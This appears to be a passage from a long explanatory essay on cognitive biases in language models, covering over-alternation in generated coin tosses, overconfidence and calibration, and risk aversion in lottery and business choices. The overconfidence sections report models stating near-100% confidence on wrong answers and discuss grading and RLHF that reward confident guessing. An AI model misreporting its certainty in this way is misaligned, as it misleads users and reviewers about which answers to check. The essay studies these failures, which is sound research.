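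Switching this often makes long runs rare. A fair coin produces at least one run of five or more identical results in about 82% of 50-toss sequences. If each toss had a 67% chance of differing from the one before, the figure would be about 32%.

People also switch too often when they invent coin tosses, and *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) puts their rate at about 60%. GPT-3.5 therefore switched more often than a fair coin but less often than a typical person, while GPT-4 switched more often than both. Scoring both models as "human-like" correctly describes the direction of their error but hides this difference.

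A firm might randomise its discounts so that customers can't time their purchases. If it used GPT-4's schedule from the Operations context, a customer who always guessed that tomorrow would differ from today would be right about 70% of the time instead of 50%.

In the early round with ChatGPT, by contrast, the average autocorrelation over ten sequences was −0.03, almost exactly what a fair coin would give. But three of the sequences had significant negative autocorrelation and one had significant positive autocorrelation. With a fair coin, about 1 sequence in 20 should be significant in one direction or the other, and the chance of four or more in ten is about 1 in 1,000. So these sequences probably weren't random either. Some alternated too much and one repeated too much, but neither error shows in the average. Ten sequences are also too few to show that the model changed between February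 and June, since the reported interval of −0.29 to 0.24 easily includes GPT-3.5's later results.

### How a text predictor comes to alternate too much

In principle, a language model could imitate a fair coin perfectly by giving "1" and "0" equal probabilities at every toss, whatever came before. The sampling software would then use random numbers to choose between them. At the settings that Chen and colleagues used, this software did not change the model's probabilities, so the excess switching must come from the probabilities themselves.

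The most natural explanation is that the model learned the bias from its pretraining text. People who make up random sequences switch too often, so in their sequences a 1 is more likely to be followed by a 0 than by another 1. A model that predicts such text well should therefore favour a switch, whether the last digit was a 1 or a 0. If it gives a switch a probability of 67% each time, the sequence will have about 33 switches after 50 rounds.

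Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked at these probabilities directly, using the same June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as Chen and colleagues. They gave each model a prompt about flipping a fair coin, followed by a short list of earlier results, and recorded the probability of heads as the next token:

| Results so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 37% | 0.1% | 49% |
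| Two heads | 32% | Under 0.1% | 43% |
| Four heads | 57% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Tails | 61% | 99.6% | 45% |
| Four tails | 53% | 100% | 55% |

After any run of heads, GPT-4 was almost certain to write tails. It was less extreme after mixed results, giving another head a probability of 32% after tails, heads, tails, heads. GPT-3.5 leaned towards switching after one or two heads but slightly favoured another head after four. Meta's Llama 3 strongly favoured another head after four, which looks more like the hot-hand fallacy. Over-alternation thus varies between models and with the length of the run.

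A higher temperature does little to correct probabilities as lopsided as GPT-4's. If tails has a probability of 99.9%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only increases the probability of heads from 0.1% to about 1%. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that higher temperatures weakened the patterns in the sequences without removing them. Above 1.5, the models started to produce nonsense.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg found mixed evidence on where the tendency comes from. The models don't seem to recite sequences from memory. When the researchers cut a model's sequence short and had the model continue it, the new results agreed with the original ones about half the time, as expected by chance, and never matched exactly. The exception was Llama 3, which began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads.

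Written-out coin tosses are also rare in text from the internet. A search of 115,000 documents from a statistics forum found 13 genuine sequences with a total of 161 tosses. These switched between heads and tails slightly too often, at 58%, but they are a negligible share of a training set with trillions of tokens. Most strings of Hs and Ts in larger collections were fragments of computer code, in which an H usually followed another H. If the models had copied the statistics of these strings, they would have repeated heads too often.

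This rules out the crudest version of the explanation, in which a model copies human coin tosses, but a model could still have learned from many kinds of text that random things look mixed and balanced. The search covered only part of the text that models train on, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. Chen and colleagues also asked for 1s and 0s rather than Hs and Ts. RLHF could also have contributed if raters preferred sequences that looked more random to them, but Van Koevering and Kleinberg did not isolate its effect.

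The broader explanation fits another of their results. They described the same task in eight ways, including rolls of a die, a random walk and a string of binary digits, and all six models they tested switched too often in every version. The models switched most often when assigning patients to a treatment or control group, with Llama 3.1 switching 80% of the time. Real trials often keep their groups balanced on purpose, so text about trials may associate random assignment with alternating between groups.

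A model's switching rate also depends partly on the layout of its answer, and Chen and colleagues used only one layout. With spaces between the letters, GPT-4 switched 68% of the time, close to the 67% implied by their results. Without spaces, it switched 60% of the time. Removing the spaces took a small version of Llama 3 from switching too much (65%) to switching too little (38%).

### Stating the odds and predicting the next toss

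GPT-4 did much better when the question asked for a probability. Bini and colleagues asked models to imagine tossing an unbiased coin 150 times and give the probability of tails on the next toss if the last one was heads. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the rational answer of 50% in all 100 calls. This matches GPT-4's mostly rational answers to other belief-based questions.

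The question is easy, though, because it states that the coin is unbiased and mentions only one earlier result, so there is no streak to suggest the wrong answer. A model can answer by repeating a standard sentence from a statistics textbook. A question with a long run of heads would have been a harder test.

The gambler's fallacy is a false belief about probability, and GPT-4 showed no sign of that belief when it estimated the chance of tails, which it always put at 50%. When it continued a sequence after four heads, it gave tails a probability of over 99%, but that was a prediction about the next word in a text. If the text is an invented sequence, tails may well be the likelier next word even though the coin is fair. "Over-alternation" is therefore a more accurate name for what Chen and colleagues measured. Similarly, a person who knows that tosses are independent may still invent a sequence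 with too few long runs.

Asking a model to predict the next toss falls between these two tasks, but it is a poor test if the coin is fair. Every guess has a 50% chance of being right, so always predicting tails after a run of heads doesn't lower the model's expected accuracy. Many researchers use a biased coin instead, because then some predictions are better than others.

Zaroukian's *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions* (November 2024) tested how GPT-4o mini, a small successor to GPT-4, predicts the next event. The prompt described a coin of unknown fairness that had landed on one side in 70 of 100 flips. Some prompts gave only the totals, and others listed all 100 results. A second scenario replaced the coin with black and white balls drawn from a bag. The best strategy is always to predict the more common result, but a model with the gambler's fallacy might predict the rarer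 one, as if it were overdue.

When GPT-4o mini had to predict a single toss, it overwhelmingly chose the more common result. When it had to predict the next ten, it chose that result only 81% of the time. Assuming the coin really does favour one side 70% of the time, this would get about 6.2 of the ten tosses right on average, compared with 7 for always choosing the common result. People often make a similar but larger error called probability matching, which here would mean predicting the common result about 70% of the time.

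The difference between one prediction and ten suggests that asking for ten brought back the problem of writing a random sequence. Ten identical predictions are the right answer, but they don't look like a series of coin tosses. Zaroukian offers other explanations, including trouble with counting. When the prompt listed the individual results, GPT-4o mini usually summarised them first, often wrongly. In one example, it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones, a total of 110 draws instead of 100.

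The wording of such a question can change the right answer completely. *BayesBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models update their beliefs, has three versions of its coin task: one says that the coin is fair, one says that it has an unknown bias, and one says neither. After five heads in a row, the probability of another head is 50% if the coin is fair. If the coin's probability of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule gives:

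(5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 6/7 ≈ 86%

Predicting another head with 86% confidence would thus be the hot-hand fallacy for the fair coin but correct for the coin with an unknown bias. If the question doesn't say which coin it is, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether a model has made a mistake. *BayesBench* uses a coin with an unknown bias in its main experiments. It also limits the model to answering A or B and varies which letter stands for heads, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a belief about the coin.

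None of these tests puts money at stake. Researchers have studied that separately, by having models bet on simulated slot machines.

### One toss at a time

A program can also get random results from a model by sending a new request for each coin toss. The model then has no earlier tosses to react to, so the gambler's fallacy can't arise, but a different problem does.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that, at a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5 answered heads to 90% of such requests and GPT-4 to 89%. Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 tosses at temperatures from 0 to 1. People also favour heads when they imagine a toss, choosing it about 80% of the time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suggest that habits of language, such as putting heads first in "heads or tails", explain the models' preference.

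The resemblance to people has limits. In earlier research, 87% of people started a sequence with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, compared with 67% when the instructions mentioned tails first. The order had the opposite effect on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen started with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% of the time when it mentioned tails first.

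GPT-4 could therefore alternate too often or repeat itself too often, depending on how a program used it. Within one reply, about two-thirds of its neighbouring tosses differed. Across separate requests with 89% heads, neighbouring tosses would differ only about 20% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), because most of them would be heads. Testing only single tosses or only sequences would reveal just one of these errors.

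### Newer models and random number generators

Models from 2025 and 2026 still have trouble producing random results unaided. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests 11 frontier models on 15 probability distributions, which are rules for how often each value should appear. When a model wrote many values in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Writing the values together probably helps because a model can see which ones it has already used and balance them out. The same sensitivity to earlier items makes models alternate too much between heads and tails when they write a series of coin tosses.

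Results also got worse as the distributions became more complex and as the models had to produce more values. The errors carried over into practical tasks. For example, when the models wrote multiple-choice questions, they did not spread the correct answers evenly across the answer positions, so a pupil who noticed the pattern could guess better than chance.

Some newer models can simulate a single coin toss quite well, but not reliably. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models gave nearly even numbers of heads and tails when prompted in one language, but almost always gave the same side when the same instructions were in another language.

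The same work found that most models chose 3, −3, 7 and −7 too often when picking whole numbers from −10 to 10. Most did far better with four-digit PINs, where their choices were close to uniform even though there were 10,000 options instead of 21. A coin toss may therefore be an unusually hard test of randomness for a language model, since a strong preference for the word "heads" or "tails" is enough to skew the results.

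These findings are mainly about how often each value appears, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how often neighbouring values differ. The findings show that the general weakness persists in models newer than GPT-4, but they don't establish that current models make the specific human error of switching too often.

A simple solution is to let a program generate the random numbers. Many current assistants can write and run code, and simulating 50 coin tosses takes one line. The model then only has to use code when a task requires it and copy out the result. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that sufficiently powerful models produce good random numbers with such tools but can't reliably sample from simple distributions without them. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no tools, so their result applies only to sequences that the models wrote unaided.

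A strong model can also work through the steps of a random number generator in writing, using ordinary arithmetic whose results look random. A toy version starts with a number, multiplies it by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and 9. Counting 8 or more as heads turns these numbers into two tails, three heads, one tail and four heads. Real generators work on the same principle with far larger numbers. Because every step has one correct answer, following the steps preserves the run of four heads, which a model guessing what a random sequence looks like might break up.

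This method is slow and uses many tokens, because the model has to write out a calculation for every number. The model also has to keep track of where the last calculation ended, or it will produce the same numbers again. The starting number is another problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* notes that models asked for a random number tend to pick 42, which probably appears unusually often in their training text. A model that always started its generator from 42 would get the proportion of switches right but write the same sequence every time. The starting number therefore has to come from outside the model, for instance from the computer's clock.

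## Overconfidence: stated confidence against the share of correct answers

Overconfidence means being surer of an answer than its accuracy justifies, and Chen and colleagues found it in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It makes wrong answers more harmful, because a manager who reads that a model is 55% sure of a figure will probably check it, but one who reads 100% may not.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is believing that one did better than one did, as when a student expects 80 points on an exam and gets 65. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student expects to be in the top tenth of the class and ends up in the middle. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is right, which often shows in ranges that are too narrow. A student who is 90% sure of scoring between 78 and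 82 is overprecise if such ranges contain the actual score only half the time.

These errors don't always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did better than others. Someone can also be overprecise about a low estimate, like the student in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) who is convinced she failed an exam she passed.

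Chen et al. and Michael et al. mainly asked models how sure they were that an answer was correct. This question can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is correct. It also doesn't measure overplacement.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model should get one in five of these answers wrong.

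The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Its weakness is that too much confidence on some answers can cancel out too little on others. Researchers therefore also use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

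ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
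| 60% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The model's average confidence is 86% and its accuracy is 80%, so the simpler measure gives only 6 points of overconfidence.

This model's confidence also doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because the answers are equally accurate at every confidence level. If the model stated 80% every time, its ECE would fall to zero, but a user still couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. So besides being well calibrated, a model should give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, an ability that researchers call discrimination.

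### Stated confidence and token probability

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking for it, and the model writes a number such as "95%". For a multiple-choice question, the researcher can also look up the probability that the model gave to the token for its answer, such as "B". The two numbers can differ because the model generates its stated confidence as text.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The calibration errors were similar, although stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The models often rounded their stated confidence to a multiple of 5%, as people do, but fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

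Token probability is a poor measure of confidence when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written that the answer should be C, it will almost certainly pick C, even if the reasoning is wrong. The probability then mostly reflects whether the model will repeat its own conclusion.

Stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Bini and colleagues asked their twelve models to give a confidence level with most answers. On preference-based questions, telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of answers with confidence above 0.9 by about 7 percentage points, and telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 6 points.

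### How sure GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were

Psychologists have often studied overconfidence with general knowledge questions, such as one from 1977 about whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. ChatGPT always answered this question correctly and with 100% confidence, so Chen and colleagues looked for questions that it sometimes got wrong. They used five of their own tests that have correct answers and followed each with "How confident are you about your previous answer (0%-100%)?" The table shows the results of the early round.

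| Test | Correct | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | 0% | 91.65% | 92 points |
| Card task | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Linda problem, reworded | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| Cognitive reflection test | 66.67% | 99.98% | 33 points |
| Disease problem | 70% | 99.88% | 30 points |
| Bus stops | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Meaning of "absinthe" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

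ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across the tests, but its stated confidence ranged only from about 92% to 100%. With each test weighted equally, its stated confidence averaged 99%, and it answered correctly half the time. It gave as high a confidence for its answers to the card task, which were all wrong, as for its answers about absinthe.

The reworded Linda problem asked how the number of bank tellers in a group of 100 people compares with the number of feminist bank tellers. In eight of ten conversations, ChatGPT replied that the relationship was impossible to determine, yet its average confidence on this test was 100%.

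In the main round, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the confidence question in all three contexts. They plotted each model's average confidence on each test against its accuracy. A well-calibrated model's points would lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Both models often overestimated their accuracy, in business wording as well as in textbook wording.

In the Standard context, GPT-4's overconfidence must have come almost entirely from the Linda problem and the card task. It made few or no errors on the other tests, so its stated confidence there couldn't have been much higher than its share of correct answers.

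### Questions chosen because they mislead people

The choice of questions can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose someone gets 90% of the answers right in a long quiz and is 90% confident in each one. If an examiner then picks out only the questions this person got wrong, their confidence on those questions is 90% and their accuracy is 0%.

Chen and colleagues did something similar, though less extreme. The Linda problem and the card task are famous because most people get them wrong, usually without noticing. The researchers advise caution in comparing their result with tests of general knowledge, where they consider GPT's high confidence justified. They claim only that GPT can be overconfident in decision-making.

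GPT-4 looked much better on a less misleading test. Bini and colleagues gave it ten multiple-choice questions about investing, such as what it means to buy a company's stock, and then asked how many it had answered correctly. They classified its estimate as rational in all 100 calls. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same result, while Llama 3 70B overestimated its score in every call, as people tend to. But the test may be too easy to reveal much about overconfidence, because a model that gets all ten questions right can't overestimate its score.

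Difficulty has a large effect on measured overconfidence even when the questions contain no trap. Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval to show this. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables.

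When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the real probability was 92.0%. The models were thus overconfident on the hard version of the task and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have found this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

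The effect occurs because the models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder. Between the easiest and hardest versions of LifeEval, the real probability fell by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence fell by only 46. Any test made up mainly of hard questions will therefore tend to show overconfidence.

Even so, a biased choice of questions doesn't fully explain the early results. ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the disease problem with an average confidence of 99.88%, even though they couldn't all be right. Most of its errors there were arithmetic mistakes, so the question's trap doesn't explain them. Its confidence also barely varied between tests, whereas the models in LifeEval at least became less confident as the task got harder.

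The size of the gap doesn't show how overconfident ChatGPT would have been on a manager's everyday questions, which are rarely designed to mislead. Chen and colleagues also report no human confidence ratings for these tasks, so "human-like" describes only the direction of the error.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Bini and colleagues tested overprecision separately by asking for ranges. The prompt lists 20 questions with numerical answers, such as the year Bell patented the telephone and the length of an Asian elephant's pregnancy. For each, the model gives a lower and an upper bound so that it is 90% sure the answer lies between them. If the ranges are well calibrated, about 18 of the 20 should contain the right answer.

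Claude 3 Opus gave rational responses in 99% of calls and Gemini 1.5 Pro in all of them, while Llama 3 70B always showed the human error. GPT-4's responses were 51% rational and 49% human-like. This was one of only two belief-based questions on which GPT-4 wasn't mostly rational.

With only twenty ranges, even a perfectly calibrated respondent would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. Repeating the prompt doesn't solve this, because it adds no new facts to the test.

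The questions may also be poorly suited to testing a language model for overprecision, because many of the answers, such as the date of the telephone patent, are in any encyclopedia. A model that reproduces the exact year can give a very narrow range and still be right every time. Overprecision is easier to detect with facts that a model can reproduce only approximately.

### How reinforcement learning changed GPT-4's calibration

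OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs and explains why pretraining tends to produce good calibration.

In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that the next token is "B" in 70% of similar cases and "A" in the other 30%. If the model gives "B" a probability of *p* and "A" the rest, its average penalty is:

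−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 50%, 0.61 if it is 70%, and 0.76 if it is 90%. It is lowest at 70%, where the model's probability matches the real frequency. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if raising or lowering all the model's higher probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty, training should already have made that change.

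Kalai and colleagues prove that even a well-calibrated pretrained model must make some errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Reinforcement learning gives the model a different incentive. Suppose that it earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that "B" is again right 70% of the time. If it picks "B" with probability *p*, its average reward is:

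0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

This is highest when *p* is 100%, so training pushes the model towards always choosing "B", even though "B" is wrong 30% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, but it still pushes the model in that direction. Token probabilities could therefore become overconfident even if the human raters cared only about accuracy.

If raters prefer firm answers to hedged ones, RLHF will also teach the model to sound certain. Michael and colleagues mention this as a possibility, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewarding confident answers, right or wrong, as a cause of overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF can worsen stated overconfidence and that tuned models are often more overconfident than their pretrained versions.

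Chen and colleagues see OpenAI's comparison as evidence that human feedback caused the overconfidence they found. That is plausible, but OpenAI's graphs show token probabilities for multiple-choice answers, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded percentages that the models stated after replying. OpenAI's comparison is also about GPT-4, while the early-round table comes from GPT-3.5.

*Wired for Overconfidence* gives some evidence of how inflated confidence arises. It identifies a small set of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. But all the models studied had already been instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether these components came from tuning or pretraining.

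### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models is another incentive for confident falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

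They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", which could encourage models to guess. As an example of such guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their solution is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth this much on average:

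*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering, while one that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

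The argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but it explains less well why the model then reports 100% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could guess and report 10% confidence without losing points. For the same reason, the grading does nothing to correct an inflated figure. The argument also rests on incentives and a review of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect.

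### Newer models and long reasoning

Models released after GPT-4 are still overconfident on average, though far less than ChatGPT was in the early round. Michael and colleagues tested 11 of them, released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident when judging whether supplied answers were true and on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

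The researchers say the models are too sure they are right, "like people". They base the comparison on earlier studies of human confidence and did not give people the same questions. It therefore supports the claim that models and people share a pattern of overconfidence, including the hard-easy effect, but doesn't show which are more overconfident.

Reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, did much better than ordinary chat models on LifeEval:

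| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Confidence given as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |
| Correlation between confidence and real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups were almost equally good at guessing the age at death, so they differed mainly in how well they judged their chances of being right. The chat models varied widely in this. GPT-4o was 59.8% confident and was right 54.5% of the time, while Claude 3 Haiku was 79.8% confident and was right 53.0% of the time.

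The long reasoning may not have caused the improvement. The reasoning models were mostly newer and more capable, and the chat models were also prompted to work step by step. LifeEval suits a model that is good at calculation, because the model could work out its chances of being right from life tables that may be in the training text. This is different from noticing that its own argument about a legal puzzle might contain a mistake.

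Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers in areas like mathematics and programming. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) suggests that this reward doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately. Even after such training, the models' stated confidence clustered around the same few values for right and wrong answers.

Developers can train a model for calibration with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. For example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

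Reinforcement learning can fail to calibrate a model's stated confidence if the model almost always states the same number. It can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that never states 40% can't learn when 40% would be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and adds an earlier training stage to fix it. The researchers have the model answer questions repeatedly, derive suitable confidence levels from its answers, and train it to state them. The model then already states a wide range of confidence levels when reinforcement learning begins. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and discrimination.

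*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduces CREDO, a method that reads confidence from the model without sampling it as text, because sampling a number prevents the training software from calculating directly how a small change in the model would affect its calibration. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and programming tasks.

A model can become better calibrated without becoming less accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence errors without harming its reasoning. The results suggest that the pretrained model already contained information about which answers were doubtful, and that training helped it express this. This is consistent with GPT-4 being well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

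Such training would matter most where software selects the answers a person checks. A company might send every answer below 90% confidence to an employee and accept the rest automatically. If a model's stated confidence is 95% for both right and wrong answers, the employee never sees the errors, and raising the threshold to 96% would send every answer to the employee.

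## Risk aversion: lotteries, gains and losses, and unknown probabilities

Risk aversion means preferring a safe option to a gamble with the same or a higher expected value. A researcher can check for overconfidence by counting a model's correct answers, but risk aversion is harder to judge because the right amount of risk depends partly on who is choosing. Chen and colleagues found risk aversion in GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 leaned towards gambling in the textbook lottery. Working out which model chose better takes some arithmetic, which contradicts the study's own scoring in two of the business vignettes.

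### Four reasons to turn down a gamble

In expected utility theory, a person is risk averse if their utility function is concave, meaning that it gets flatter as the amount of money rises. The square root is one such function. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, but its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as the utility of a certain $25. Someone with this utility function and no other money would therefore swap the gamble for any certain sum above $25. Economists call the $25 the gamble's certainty equivalent.

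People also turn down gambles for other reasons. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so a loss-averse person might refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Probability weighting means treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is. People tend to overweight small probabilities, which makes both lottery tickets and insurance more attractive. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse person might bet on a coin toss but refuse the same bet on a match between two teams they have never heard of.

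Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose between gambles when the odds are known. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, applied a later version of it to language models. In this version, a gain or loss of *x* with probability *p* has a value of *v(x)* × *w(p)*, where:

*v(x)* = *x*^α for gains, and −λ(−*x*)^β for losses

*w(p)* = *p*^φ / (*p*^φ + (1 − *p*)^φ)^(1/φ)

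An α below 1 produces risk aversion for gains, and a β below 1 produces risk seeking for losses. A λ above 1 means loss aversion. If φ is below 1, the person overweights low probabilities and underweights high ones.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical human values of 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, and a φ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, an 80% chance of winning $4,000 scores about 898 and a certain $3,000 scores about 1,148, so the person takes the certain money. If the same sums are losses, the gamble scores about −989λ and the certain loss about −1,148λ, so the person gambles. Loss aversion (λ) multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice and can't explain why people switch to gambling when they face losses.

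### When the safer lottery is a mistake

Lottery A pays $5.50 or $4.50 and has an expected value of $5. The improved lottery B pays $9.50 or $1 and has an expected value of $5.25. With square-root utility, A is the better choice for someone who owns nothing else, but expected utility theory is usually applied to a person's total wealth, including the prize.

For someone with square-root utility and savings of *W*, the risk in a small gamble lowers its value by roughly its variance divided by 4*W*. The variance of B is 18.06, so with savings of $10,000, the risk lowers B's value by about 18.06 / 40,000 = $0.00045, or a twentieth of a cent. B pays 25 cents more on average, so this person should choose B, as should anyone with the same utility function and more than about $13.

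Some people are more cautious than that, but enough caution to justify choosing A has absurd consequences. Suppose a person is equally averse to a given bet however rich they are, with the utility function *u(x)* = −*e*^(−*ax*). They will prefer A only if *a* is above about 0.028. But someone that cautious would also refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $25 or winning a billion dollars. Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this argument in 2000.

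The other version of the question, where the expected values are equal, can't reveal a mistake, because even the slightest risk aversion justifies choosing A. Chen and colleagues write that a rational chooser would have no preference here, but that is only true of someone who is indifferent to risk.

In the Standard context, GPT-3.5 significantly favoured B when B had the higher expected value, while GPT-4 significantly favoured A in both versions. The weaker model therefore gave the better answer when B's expected value was higher. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose the risky lottery 84% less often than GPT-3.5 when the expected values were equal, and 93% less often when B's was higher.

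The Inventory context multiplies the sums by a thousand and presents them as profits from two order quantities. GPT-4 again preferred the safe option. According to the study's appendix, GPT-3.5 took a lot of risk here too, but the two models didn't clearly differ in this context, so GPT-3.5 can't have gambled very often. A company with $1 million should take the riskier order, since with square-root utility the risk costs it about $5 and the order earns $250 more on average. A firm that would go bankrupt if it earned only $1,000 has a good reason to play safe, but the vignette gives no such reason.

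ChatGPT had done better in the early round. In nine of ten conversations it called the choice between equal lotteries a matter of risk tolerance, and in nine of ten it chose B once B had the higher expected value. It typically calculated both expected values before answering. In the main round, the question ended with "Lottery [INSERT]", which may have led the models to fill in a letter without calculating the expected values.

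The order of the options may also have mattered, because the safe option came first in both the Standard and Inventory contexts. Order can't fully explain the effect, since GPT-4 also chose a certain $3,000 when it came second. The published vignettes list the lotteries in only one order, so they can't show how much of the effect came from position.

### A staffing plan with the numbers reversed

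The Operations context turns the lottery into a decision about nurses in an emergency room. Scheduling fewer nurses costs $9,500 on a busy weekend, when the hospital has to call in agency staff, and $1,000 on a quiet one. Scheduling more nurses costs $5,500 or $4,500. Busy and quiet weekends are equally likely, so the expected costs are:

Fewer nurses: 0.5 × $9,500 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $5,250

More nurses: 0.5 × $5,500 + 0.5 × $4,500 = $5,000

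Chen and colleagues label this the version in which the riskier option has the higher expected value. The label fits the lottery, where the sums are prizes, but here they are costs. The plan with more nurses is both safer and cheaper on average, so choosing it isn't a bias.

This changes what the results mean. The researchers report that GPT-4 was neither risk averse nor risk seeking on this question (p = 0.201). If all 30 calls gave a clear choice, that corresponds to 19 choices of the safe plan and 11 of the risky one. GPT-4 therefore looked less biased here than in the other contexts, even though it recommended the worse plan in about a third of calls. GPT-3.5 chose the risky plan less often when that plan's cost on a busy weekend rose from $9,000 to $9,500. The difference was borderline but in the right direction.

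### Certain gains and certain losses
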